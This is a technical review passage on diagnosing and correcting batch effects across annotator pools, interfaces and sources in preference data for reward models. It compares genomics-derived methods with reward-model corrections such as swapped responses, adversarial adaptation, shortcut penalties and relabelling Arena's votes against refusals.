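To detect batch effects, genomics researchers use control genes that the disease doesn't affect. The closest equivalent in preference data is a pair of equally good responses, because any consistent choice between them must come from something other than quality. The clearest example is a pair of identical responses. If annotators choose the left one 55% of the time, the interface or their habits have introduced order bias. However, identical responses can't show how strongly a feature affects annotators' choices, because they don't differ in any feature.

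To compare slopes between batches, the two responses in a pair must have the same content and differ in one feature, such as formatting. The comparison doesn't assume that they are equal in quality, which nobody can prove, since formatting may well make an answer better. If pool A chooses the formatted version 60% of the time and pool B 50%, their tastes or circumstances differ, regardless of which version is better. An AI judge isn't a neutral way to decide which is better, for reasons discussed below with MultiPref.

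A language model usually has to write these pairs, and its edits can introduce other differences. Comparing two rewrites, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, is therefore safer.

Control pairs also overstate the percentage shift on ordinary pairs. A slope of 0.4 raises the chance of choosing one of two equal responses from 50% to 60%. If that response is already ahead by two points of log-odds, the same slope raises its chance only from 88% to 92%. Developers should therefore use the log-odds shift from control pairs, not the percentage shift, to estimate the effect on ordinary pairs.

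### Why principal components mislead

Principal component analysis (PCA) suits genomics because every sample has a reading for every gene. Preference data mostly have one label per pair, so developers would have to run PCA on embeddings of the text. The leading components will describe topics, languages and length. If two annotator pools judge random halves of the same pairs, the embeddings of the two halves will look alike even when the pools have opposite preferences. PCA can also miss small batch effects, as it does in genomics.

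Guided PCA, which looks for differences between batch averages, has an additional problem. If the developer subtracts one response's embedding from the other's in random order, positive and negative differences cancel and every batch averages about zero. Subtracting the rejected response from the chosen one does use the labels, but for weak preferences the average is then approximately

½ · V · β

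where V is the covariance matrix of the feature differences and β contains the slopes. Batches with equal slopes can therefore have different averages. If the slope for bold text is 0.4 in both, but a quarter of pairs differ in it in one batch and only 1% in the other, the averages are 0.05 and 0.002. Guided PCA would report a batch effect that comes entirely from the response models.

PCA could be useful on a table with a row for each annotator, a column for each pair, and the annotator's choice in each cell. Annotators who choose alike would cluster, and the developer could check whether the clusters match the annotator pools. This requires many annotators to judge the same pairs.

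### Shared items as travelling volunteers

When two annotator pools judge the same pairs, a difference in their choices can't come from the prompts or the responses. Imaging researchers send the same volunteers to every site for the same reason.

PRISM has no shared items. MultiPref is better because two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of its 10,461 comparisons. Its records would also suit most of the tests above. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses the dataset to study preference strength, they cover 227 annotators and include how strongly each person preferred a response, separate judgements of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and the time spent.

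Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared the expert and crowdworker pools on the 2,885 items where the members of each pool agreed with each other. The pools chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these items. Three AI judges Jha tested agreed with the crowdworkers more than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points, so using such a judge as the reference would favour the crowdworkers.

The 9.2% alone doesn't show that the pools have different preferences, because two pools with the same preferences would also disagree sometimes. If everyone chose the better response 82% of the time and there were no ties, about 9% of such items would have opposite winners by chance. Jha reports that the two experts on an item disagreed half the time, so disagreement is common even among experts.

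A permutation test provides the missing baseline. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) used one to study whether annotators explain labels in their own styles. It left each item's answers unchanged, shuffled the annotators' identities among them 5,000 times, and counted a difference as real only if it exceeded what the shuffled data produced. For MultiPref, we can shuffle "expert" and "crowdworker" among an item's four labels. If two people chose A and two chose B, there are six ways to pick the two experts, and two of them put the experts on one side and the crowdworkers on the other. If the two pools label identically, that split should therefore appear in about a third of two-against-two items. A noticeably higher share would be evidence of a real difference between the pools.

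Model rankings are a poor substitute for this test, partly because a reward model learns from individual labels. The six models in MultiPref kept the same order whichever pool Jha used, but switching pools changed their win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 points. Jha estimates that a similar leaderboard with ten models would have an 86% chance of at least one change in order.

### What collection has to record and arrange

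Most of these tests can't be run later if nobody kept the records. Each label needs a record of its annotator pool, interface version, prompt source, and date, and of the model that wrote each response. Recording an anonymous code for each annotator and the position of each response on the screen takes almost no extra work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk would also keep session times, the dates of changes to the guidelines, and a log of each annotator's other tasks, which public datasets usually lack.

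Developers should also release the individual labels. Jha excluded HelpSteer2 because it contained only averages. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which argues for preserving annotator disagreement, notes that an update has since added the individual labels.

If each annotator pool uses its own interface, the developer can't tell from shared items whether the pools differ because of the people or the interface. To separate the two, the developer has to randomly assign half of each pool to each interface. If vendors insist on their own software, a few annotators from each vendor could spend a day using the other's. The developer should also assign response pairs to pools at random, so that the pools see the same kinds of prompts and responses on average. Their slopes are then comparable even on pairs that only one pool judged.

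Nobody can assign pairs to dates after the data is collected, but a developer can save a fixed set of pairs and collect new labels on it every month. New annotators should judge some of these pairs, since returning annotators may remember their earlier answers. The set should include pairs that differ in the features that matter.

### How many labels does a comparison need?

Suppose the developer wants to know whether two pools differ in how often they choose the formatted response, and would like to detect a difference between 55% and 45%. For independent labels, the number needed from each pool is

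n = (z₁ + z₂)² · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The usual 5% significance level gives z₁ = 1.96, and an 80% chance of detecting the difference gives z₂ = 0.84. Then

n = 2.80² · 0.495 / 0.10² ≈ 390

Labels from one annotator aren't independent, because someone who likes lists will choose them repeatedly. If each person gives m labels and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the developer has to multiply n by the design effect:

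D = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ

With 20 labels per annotator and ρ = 0.05, D is 1.95, so each pool needs about 760 labels. The table shows how this total changes with the number of labels per annotator.

| Labels per annotator | Design effect | Labels per pool | Annotators per pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 390 | 390 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 470 | 94 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 760 | 38 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 2,310 | 24 |

Asking the same people for more labels soon stops helping. Even with unlimited labels per person, each pool needs at least n · ρ annotators, or about 20.

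The value of 0.05 is a plausible assumption. Movva and colleagues found that people vary in their taste for paragraphs and lists, and the amount of variation implies a correlation of about 0.04 for pairs that differ by one standard deviation in this feature. For pairs two standard deviations apart, the correlation is about 0.15, which would raise the requirement to roughly 1,500 labels per pool. Control pairs with a deliberately sharp contrast may be closer to 0.15.

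Each pool needs fewer labels when both label the same pairs, because both then get the same mix of easy and hard ones. If the chance of choosing the formatted response varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the requirement falls from 390 independent labels per pool to about 290. Testing twelve features instead of one raises the requirement from 390 to about 680, if the developer divides the significance level by twelve to limit false alarms.

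Smaller differences take many more labels to detect. Distinguishing 53% from 50% takes about 4,350 independent labels per pool, or 8,500 with the clustering above. A difference this small can still matter, because with τ = 0.1 optimisation could turn three points into 27.

### A verdict on each diagnostic

In the last column, "experiment" means researchers have tried the diagnostic on preference data or a reward model, and "reasoning" means the verdict follows from the arguments above or from other fields.

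| Diagnostic | What it assumes | Does that hold here? | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of collection variables | Someone recorded the variables that matter | Rarely in public data | Always do it first; it shows what the data can't separate, not whether anything is wrong | Reasoning |
| Source classifier on prompts or responses | Batches that look different have different labels | No | Good for finding recognisable batches, useless alone for finding conflicts | Experiment for recognition, reasoning for conflicts |
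| Source classifier on reward-model representations | The score uses whatever the representations contain | Not necessarily | Follow up by changing the apparent source of the prompt | Reasoning |
| Regression for batch-specific slopes | The features are complete and equally well measured in every batch | Partly | The best test for existing data, after allowing for reliability and topic | Experiment |
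| Leave-one-batch-out test | Held-out pairs are as easy as the others | Often not | Useful with a model trained inside the held-out batch and with log loss | Experiment for held-out annotators, reasoning for other batches |
| Automatic shortcut search | Patterns that predict the label are artifacts | Often not | A good source of features for the regression; doesn't reveal their origin | Experiment for finding patterns, reasoning for origin |
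| Control pairs | The responses differ only in the intended feature | Roughly, with careful rewriting | Good for comparing batches that all judge the same pairs | Experiment on people and reward models, reasoning for batches |
| Principal components | The batch effect is a large difference in the inputs | No | Skip it, unless many people judged the same items | Reasoning |
| Shared items with a permutation test | The shared pairs resemble the rest | If the developer chooses them well | The strongest test of a difference between pools; needs random assignment to find the cause | Experiment for shared items, reasoning for the permutation test |

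## Which batch-effect corrections work on preference data?

Genomics researchers mostly correct batch effects by adjusting the measurements themselves, but in a reward model a useful correction has to change the batch-specific slopes. Most methods designed for reward models do this, though their designers have usually tested them on length and style rather than on differences between collections.

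### Why ComBat has little to correct

ComBat adjusts each batch's average and spread. If a developer applies it to ratings, with each annotator as a batch, adjusting the average has no effect on preference pairs, because a generous annotator rates both responses higher by the same amount.

*On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) reports that reward models fine-tuned from the same small language model on different preference datasets produced different score distributions for the same responses. A difference in average score between reward models doesn't show that their datasets conflict, because training on pairs fits only the differences between scores and leaves the average undetermined.

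The closest published relative of ComBat for reward models comes from Raj (2026), in *PEBS*. After training a reward model on PRISM, Raj fitted a line for each of 1,394 participants that converts the model's score into that person's own rating:

rating = m_a · score + b_a

Here b_a is the person's offset, or generosity, and m_a is the number of rating points they give for each point of reward. People with few ratings get a line closer to the average one, much as ComBat moves a small batch's estimate towards the average. The typical error in predicting a person's other ratings fell by 8.58%, from 25.52 to 23.33 points on the 100-point scale. Accuracy on preference pairs was 68.34% before and after the correction. Raj proves that this accuracy can't change as long as every m_a is positive, because such a line keeps responses in the same order. Most of the improvement in predicted ratings came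 from the offsets, and it appeared even when the reward scores were shuffled.

The multipliers m_a can still improve predicted probabilities. With them, log loss on held-out pairs fell by 5.7%, and most of the gain came from a minority of participants. Raj attributes this gain to people with unusual offsets, but offsets cancel within a pair, so unusual multipliers are the more likely source. One multiplier per batch is therefore worth keeping to allow for careless annotators.

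Applying ComBat to the text representations inside a reward model is riskier. If the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, subtracting a batch's average from both responses again leaves the difference between their scores unchanged, but equalising the spread changes it. Suppose each extra word adds 0.01 to the log-odds of winning in two batches, but response lengths have a standard deviation of 200 words in one and only 50 in the other, because of a word limit. After ComBat, one unit of adjusted length adds four times as much to the log-odds in the first batch as in the second. The correction has created a batch-specific slope even though the annotators had identical tastes.

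If the developer treats each response model as a batch, the correction removes real differences in quality between models. Suppose a typical GPT-4 answer is two points better than a typical Flan-T5 answer and should win 88% of the time. Subtracting each model's average score makes the two look equally good, and the predicted win rate drops to 50%.

*BiasReducer* (2026) edits a reward model along directions that correspond to particular attributes, not batches. It learns the directions from 53,678 Skywork pairs and uses another 13,172 to choose how far to edit. This method is more selective than ComBat, but someone still has to decide which attributes shouldn't affect the reward.

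### A Bradley–Terry model with batch-specific slopes

A version of ComBat for preference data should drop the offsets and estimate slopes. For a pair in batch k, let

P(A ≻ B | x, k) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) + Σ_j s_jk · Δf_j ), with s_jk ~ N(0, v_j)

Here r is a reward common to all batches, and Δf_j is how much more of feature j response A has. The batch's slope for that feature departs from the common one by s_jk, and v_j is the variance of these departures across batches. Training then minimises

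− Σ log σ( … ) + Σ_jk s_jk² / (2 · v_j)

The first term is the usual loss, with the chosen response as A. The second follows from the normal distribution and penalizes large departures. Thousands of labels in a batch can outweigh this penalty, but a few dozen mostly can't. ComBat stabilizes a gene's estimate using other genes from the same batch, whereas this model stabilizes a batch's slope using the slopes of other batches.

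For a single feature, the result is approximately

shrunken slope = β + w_k · (b_k − β), with w_k = v / (v + e_k²)

where β is the common slope, b_k is the slope that batch k would get on its own, and e_k is its standard error. Raj uses the same weight for individual annotators.

Suppose three batches contain pairs that differ only in formatting, and experience with earlier batches suggests a variance v of 0.25.

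| Batch | Pairs | Formatted answer wins | Own slope | Standard error | Weight w | Shrunken slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 73% | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| B | 400 | 60% | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| C | 25 | 40% | −0.41 | 0.41 | 0.60 | −0.07 |

The two larger batches keep their slopes in the hierarchical model. Batch C's labels seem to favor less formatting, but 25 pairs are weak evidence, so the model moves that batch's slope close to zero. The common slope is 0.44. An ordinary reward model trained on all 2,425 pairs would learn a slope of 0.87, because batch A supplies 82% of the labels. In the hierarchical model, batch A contributes only 39% of the common slope.

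The variance v is hard to estimate from so few batches. With three well-measured slopes, the 95% interval for the standard deviation would run from about half to six times the estimate. A developer would need more batches, or would have to assume that several features vary to a similar degree.

A more serious problem is that the common reward r also depends on the prompt. If prompts reveal the batch, r can give formatting more weight on the kinds of prompts found in batch A, and the model doesn't penalize this. The estimated s_jk would then be near zero, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the batches don't differ. The model works best when batches share prompts, or at least kinds of prompts. Otherwise the developer has to restrict how much r's slopes can vary with the prompt, which would also suppress real differences, such as the greater value of conciseness in summaries.

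Related models exist for individual annotators. Movva and colleagues started from the common slope when estimating each person's taste for paragraphs or lists. With only a few conversations per person, they got larger gains by choosing the conversations with the sharpest contrast in formatting. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) applies a hierarchical Bradley–Terry model to clinicians' judgements, with parameters for each annotator to limit overfitting. Neither study tests slopes for whole batches inside a full reward model.

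### Whose slopes should apply to new users?

During training, the model has access to the batch each label came from. A new user belongs to none of these batches, so someone has to choose the slope. The last column below shows the result of taking a language model that formats half of its answers and optimising it with τ = 0.5.

| Slope applied to new users | Predicted preference for the formatted answer | Formatted answers after optimisation |
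|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pooled model (0.87) | 71% | 85% |
| Common slope (0.44) | 61% | 71% |
| Batch A (0.99) | 73% | 88% |
| Batch B (0.41) | 60% | 69% |
| Batch C (−0.07) | 48% | 47% |

The right choice depends on why the batches differ. If batch C is the only one from the country where the product will launch, its slope may be the best guide despite the small sample. If batch B's interface displayed bullet points incorrectly, the developer should ignore B's difference from the other batches.

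The common slope depends on how the developer defines a batch, so it isn't a neutral option. If a vendor delivers in six weekly instalments and each counts as a separate batch, that vendor gets up to six times the influence on the slope. Ordinary pooling isn't neutral either. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the sampling scheme, the label model and the loss function together determine how pooling aggregates people's preferences.

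### Could surrogate variables find the unwanted influence?

Surrogate variable analysis (SVA) removes widespread patterns that the known conditions don't explain. Like principal components, it is hard to apply to preference data because a preference pair usually has only one label. A developer would have to look for patterns across each annotator's labels instead. They could, for example, train one reward model on everyone's labels, record how each person's choices differ from its predictions on each feature, and extract the main pattern in these differences.

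In Community Alignment, the main pattern would probably be the preference for paragraphs or lists, which varied about twice as much between people as any other feature. SVA would therefore first remove a stable and genuine disagreement, just as it removed the difference between male and female cell lines when sex was not specified as a variable to preserve.

Frozen SVA, which Parker and colleagues designed for new patients, doesn't transfer well to preference data either. It relies on the new sample's own gene readings, but a new prompt has no labels and gives only indirect clues about the user's tastes.

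### What would play the role of a control gene?

A developer can use control pairs to compare batches even if one response in a pair is better than the other. But to correct the data with them, as genomics researchers do with control genes, the developer needs pairs in which the intended users don't prefer either response. Unless the two responses are identical, someone has to decide that the difference between them shouldn't matter.

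A developer who wants bold text to have no value in itself could plausibly measure its unwanted effect with pairs of correct answers to the same arithmetic problem, one with bold text and one without. The developer could then subtract the slope estimated on these pairs from the slope on all other prompts, assuming the effect is equally strong there. But annotators who ignore bold text when checking a sum may still reward it in travel advice, and the correction would then be too small.

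*One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) formalises a similar idea. It treats the recorded preferences as a mixture of the target preference and several sources of bias, and assumes that the developer has an auxiliary dataset for each source. With one source, the mixture is

p_observed = (1 − q) · p_target + q · p_bias

where q is the share of the bias. Suppose the formatted answer wins 64% of comparisons and a fifth of the labels come from a process that always picks it. The target preference is then (0.64 − 0.20)/0.80 = 55%.

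The same equation also describes an unbiased dataset in which a fifth of the people always want formatting, perhaps because headings help them navigate with a screen reader. The correction would remove their preference and leave only the other people's 55%. Because the numbers are the same in both cases, the developer needs outside evidence about who gave the labels and why.

### Swapping responses between prompts

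*RRM*, which Liu and colleagues published in 2024, is a common baseline for methods designed specifically for reward models. It treats anything whose appeal doesn't depend on the prompt as an artifact. The procedure has three steps:

1. Take the two responses to a prompt and add four responses from two other randomly chosen examples.
2. Pair each relevant response with each irrelevant one, and label the relevant one as the winner. This gives eight pairs.
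3. Pair the irrelevant responses with each other and label all six pairs as ties.

A long, neatly formatted answer about gardening now loses to a plain answer about the South African president, so length and formatting predict the winner less reliably.

The original data were 700,000 pairs from eight datasets, including HH-RLHF and Stanford Human Preferences. Liu and colleagues scored half of the new pairs with an ordinary reward model and kept those on which its probability was off by at least 0.2. This gave them 2.4 million training pairs in total. They then compared the two reward models on RewardBench.

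| Training data | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 97.8% | 51.5% | 78.5% | 94.6% | 80.6% |
| Original and swapped pairs | 96.5% | 65.6% | 83.9% | 90.6% | 84.2% |

When each model picked the best of 64 responses, the picks averaged 2,992 characters for the model trained without swapped pairs and 1,770 for the model trained with them. In another test, the researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the winning responses in training. The model trained with swapped pairs was less likely than the other to select responses with that phrase. The ties contributed little, since a language model trained without them did almost as well.

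*RRM* tests its method on length and an artificial phrase. Its data came from eight collections, but it doesn't check whether the reward model's slopes still vary with the source of the prompt, and the method gives no reason to expect that they don't. If annotators prefer refusals on prompts like HH-RLHF's and compliance on prompts like Arena's, the preference depends on the prompt, so the method treats it as legitimate. It also treats a real preference that applies to every prompt, such as a liking for polite answers, as an artifact.

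### Adding pairs in which a feature loses

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct specific biases in reward models trained on the Skywork collection. They looked for training pairs in which neither response had a given feature, such as jargon, and used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected response. They then fine-tuned the reward model on pairs that labeled the originally preferred response as better than the rewritten one. They also mixed in ordinary Arena examples to keep the data from becoming too artificial.

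The reward models had disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of test pairs, averaged over five features. Fine-tuning reduced this to 32.5%, and overall scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The average hides opposite results for different features:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 points (40.6% to 44.4%) |
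| List structure | +4.7 points (12.6% to 17.3%) |

The researchers attribute the two increases to overcorrection. The models' liking for lists had matched people's before fine-tuning, but in the new pairs the response with a list always lost. Such pairs push a slope down whether or not it was too high. Adding the feature to the winner equally often would push the slope towards zero, and having people label the new pairs would push it towards their actual preference. (There were only 100 test pairs per feature, so chance may explain part of the increases.)

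This method is good for features the developer has already identified as problems. It could correct a collection artifact, such as one vendor's stock phrase, but the experiment didn't involve a known artifact.

### Making two sources look alike

Wu and Choudhury's DIAL (unrelated to the 2026 method for order effects) adapts adversarial training to reward models. It needs labelled pairs from a source domain and unlabelled text from a target domain. A language model feeds two output layers. One learns to predict the source's preference labels, and the other, the critic, learns to measure how far apart the source and target texts are in the model's representations. Training adjusts the language model to improve the label predictions and reduce the distance measured by the critic.

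| Labelled source | Unlabelled target | Source labels only | DIAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Reddit comments | Korean, Thai and Chinese translations | 62.1% | 66.1% |
| Reddit comments rewritten formally | The original comments | 67.1% | 70.3% |
| Ten safety examples | The rest of the safety dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Fragments of student arguments | Full essays | Correlation of 0.508 | Correlation of 0.556 |

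The first three rows show accuracy. In the last row, a simpler baseline did slightly better than DIAL (0.562), and training on labelled essays reached 0.855.

None of these transfers changes the annotator pool or interface. In the first two, the labels on both sides came from the same kind of Reddit votes, so the right preferences stayed the same while the text changed. The test closest to a collection difference involved a change in the model that wrote the responses. Wu and Choudhury repeatedly adapted the reward model to a language model's latest responses as the language model was trained with reinforcement learning. With this adaptation, the language model improved faster and learned better when to refuse a potentially harmful request.

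DIAL can't help when people in the target have different preferences from people in the source, because it never sees the target's labels. The researchers also warn that it can match the wrong concepts. If the source rewards picking a fruit over a vegetable and the target rewards the reverse, the model may align fruits with vegetables without learning the task they share. Similarly, it could align refusals in one preference dataset with helpful answers in another.

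Hiding the batch also does little good when the batches' labels conflict. In the earlier example of two pools with opposite tastes, hiding it perfectly would replace the formatting slopes of +0.78 and −0.78 with a single slope of 0. A programmer who dislikes formatting would benefit, but predictions would get worse for most people in both pools.

### Penalising named shortcuts

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, measure possible shortcuts in every response and train the reward model to depend on them less. Simple rules count length and variety of vocabulary, while GPT-4o rates qualities such as sycophancy. For each pair, the loss is

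− log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − c₁ · K ) + c₂ · R

K is close to 1 if the two responses have similar shortcut features and close to 0 if those features are very different. Subtracting K gives slightly more weight to pairs whose outcome the shortcuts can't explain. The effect is small because c₁ never exceeds 0.1. For two responses with equal scores, the subtraction raises the gradient from 0.50 to at most 0.525. R is the sum of the squared correlations between the scores and each shortcut feature across the examples in one training step.

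Ye and colleagues trained their model on a data mixture from the same project as the one used in *RRM*. It scored 87.8% on RewardBench and 71.0% on RM-Bench, a benchmark with misleading differences in style. The best earlier results they list are 87.0% and 70.1%. On RM-Bench's hard questions, the model scored 46.9%, below several older models. The scores it gave to responses had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, the only three shortcuts tested.

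Zero correlation between a reward model's scores and a feature isn't always the right target. If people prefer longer answers to complicated questions because they need the detail, a good reward model's scores should correlate with length. One of the features the researchers extract is GPT-4o's rating of helpfulness, and a score unrelated to helpfulness would be useless. The method could target a batch by including batch-specific features, such as a response model's characteristic phrases, but the researchers don't test this.

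### Giving less weight to sensitive pairs

Another approach is to keep every label but reduce the influence of those that a model seems to explain by style. In the method of Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, simple rules remove formatting, padding or stock phrases from the chosen response while trying to preserve its content. The current reward model then scores both versions, and the pair gets the weight

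w = max( 0.1, 1 − sensitivity )

Sensitivity is the average change in the chosen response's lead over the rejected response, plus a penalty if the edited version scores below the rejected one. For example, if removing the bullet points shrinks the lead from 1.2 to 0.7, the pair counts half as much.

In tests with two sizes of the Qwen3 language model trained on HelpSteer3, the method raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard questions from 41.3% to 50.0% for the smaller model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the larger one. When the weights were calculated once before training, the smaller model scored 38.5%, worse than with no weights, because an untrained reward model hasn't yet learned the shortcuts that the method is meant to detect.

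All the training data came from one dataset, so the experiment doesn't compare collections. Where it matters who gave the labels, DynaCF could suppress real tastes, because it discounts the kind of label a person gives when they prefer one of two equally accurate answers for having a list.

### Reversing Arena's votes against refusals

Only one of these experiments targets a known conflict between collections. Arena visitors dislike refusals, while HH-RLHF's labels show the opposite preference. To counter the visitors' dislike, Movva and colleagues ranked Arena's pairs by how strongly one response refused and the other complied, then reversed the labels of up to 1,000 of the top pairs. They trained reward models on the original and altered data.

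Accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Guessing gives 25%, so the original model had tended to score unsafe answers higher than safe ones. Accuracy on the other subjects stayed within the original model's margin of error. Reversing the same kind of vote in Arena's public rankings also moved 16 of 30 language models by at least 50 Elo points.

This is strong evidence that a small, targeted change can undo a preference a reward model learned from a collection. It doesn't show that the votes were mistakes, because the relabelling replaced the visitors' judgement with the developer's safety policy. That is reasonable if the labels are supposed to apply the policy, but reversing votes on political opinions in the same way would be much harder to defend. The method also depends on an accurate feature, because otherwise it would reverse justified votes against unnecessary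 refusals.

### Reweighting towards the intended users

If the pools differ because their members want different things, the developer can at least make each pool count in proportion to its share of the users. Suppose pool A supplied 8,000 labels and pool B 2,000, but half of the users resemble each pool. Each label from A would count 0.625 times and each label from B 2.5 times. In the earlier example, where the pools have opposite tastes, this weighting lowers the learned slope for formatting from +0.57 to 0.

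Reweighting reduces precision, so these 10,000 labels now provide about as much information as 6,400 equally weighted ones. The result is still a compromise, but it now reflects the users instead of the vendors' delivery schedules. Reweighting also can't represent people whom nobody recruited.

Developers who don't know the users' tastes can weight pairs by how much their prompts resemble the users' prompts, but this corrects only the mix of topics, not the annotators' preferences. It also works badly when the training prompts are easy to tell apart from the users' prompts. If a classifier gives a prompt a 96.5% probability of coming from the training source, the usual weight is 0.035/0.965, or about 0.04. When most prompts get weights this low, the few that look more like the users' prompts dominate the training.

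A sample of labels from the intended users is a better guide. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) uses a separate target dataset to weight training pairs from mixed sources, and reports success on real human preferences in several settings. Such a method can account for both conflicting labels and unfamiliar prompts if the target labels come from the intended users and are collected through a suitable interface.

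### Telling the model where a label came from

A source label is an extra input that identifies the batch, so a single reward model can learn a slope of +1 for pool A and −1 for pool B instead of a compromise. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a practical version that marks each kind of preference data with a different system prompt (an instruction at the start of the input). The goal was to handle conflicting preferences in one reward model, whereas Meta had used separate reward models for Llama 2.

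Unlike the hierarchical model, a source label doesn't require a list of features. But it doesn't move a small batch's estimates towards the average or show the developer which preferences the batches share. The developer also has to choose a label for new users. Hiding the label in some training examples would let the model score responses without one, but those scores would again reflect a compromise between the pooled batches.

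Giving a reward model a label as an input helps only if the label varies independently of the prompt. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's HH-RLHF experiment, reward models that received the labeller's objective as an input still did little better than guessing on unfamiliar combinations of objective and prompt type. This happened when each objective always came with its own type of prompt in training, because the models could then predict the training labels from the prompts without learning what the objective meant.

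### When annotators and interface never vary separately

Suppose vendor 1's annotators use one interface and have a formatting slope of 0.9, while vendor 2's use another and have a slope of 0.3. The data determine only the combined effect of annotators and interface, here a difference of 0.6, just as batch and disease effects can't be separated when all the tumours are in one batch. A source label would reproduce both slopes and an adversary would hide the difference, but neither would show whether the annotators or the interface caused it.

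A hierarchical model is more misleading, because it produces a separate estimate for each effect. It assigns 0.3 to each if the developer assumes that annotators and interfaces vary equally, but 0.45 to annotators and 0.15 to the interface if the developer assumes that the variance between annotators is three times as large. The labels are the same in both cases, and the split comes entirely from the assumption.

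### A verdict on each correction

| Correction | Main risk | Tested on a real collection difference? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComBat on ratings | Leaves slopes for individual features uncorrected | On differences between raters in PRISM | Useful for predicting ratings; can't improve the ranking of responses |
| ComBat on text representations | Creates slopes or removes differences in quality | Not on preference data | Avoid |
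| Bradley–Terry model with shrunken batch slopes | The common reward absorbs the differences through the prompt | Only in versions for individual annotators | The best fit in principle; needs overlapping prompts and several batches |
| Surrogate variables | Removes the strongest honest disagreement | No | Avoid as an automatic correction |
| Control pairs | Removes a minority's preference | No | Use only where outside evidence shows that the difference shouldn't count |
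| Swapped responses (*RRM*) | Keeps batch effects that depend on the prompt | No, only length and an artificial phrase | Good against general style shortcuts |
| Counterfactual pairs | Overcorrects | No, only five named features | Good for a known artifact, if people label the new pairs |
| DIAL | Aligns the wrong concepts or hides a real conflict | On changing response models, but not on annotators or interfaces | Use when the text changes and the preferences don't |
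| Penalties on named shortcuts | Removes useful correlations | No, only length, tone and sycophancy | Reasonable for a short and carefully chosen list |
| Dynamic weights (DynaCF) | Discounts real tastes in style | No, one dataset | Promising against style shortcuts |
| Relabelling | Replaces people's views with the developer's | Yes, Arena's votes against refusals | Effective where the developer has a clear rule |
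| Reweighting | Still produces a compromise | On mixed sources with separate target data | Use when the developer knows who the users are |
| Source label | The model ignores it if prompts already reveal the source | On HH-RLHF's two objectives, with partly synthetic labels | Useful if batches share prompts; someone must choose the label for new users |
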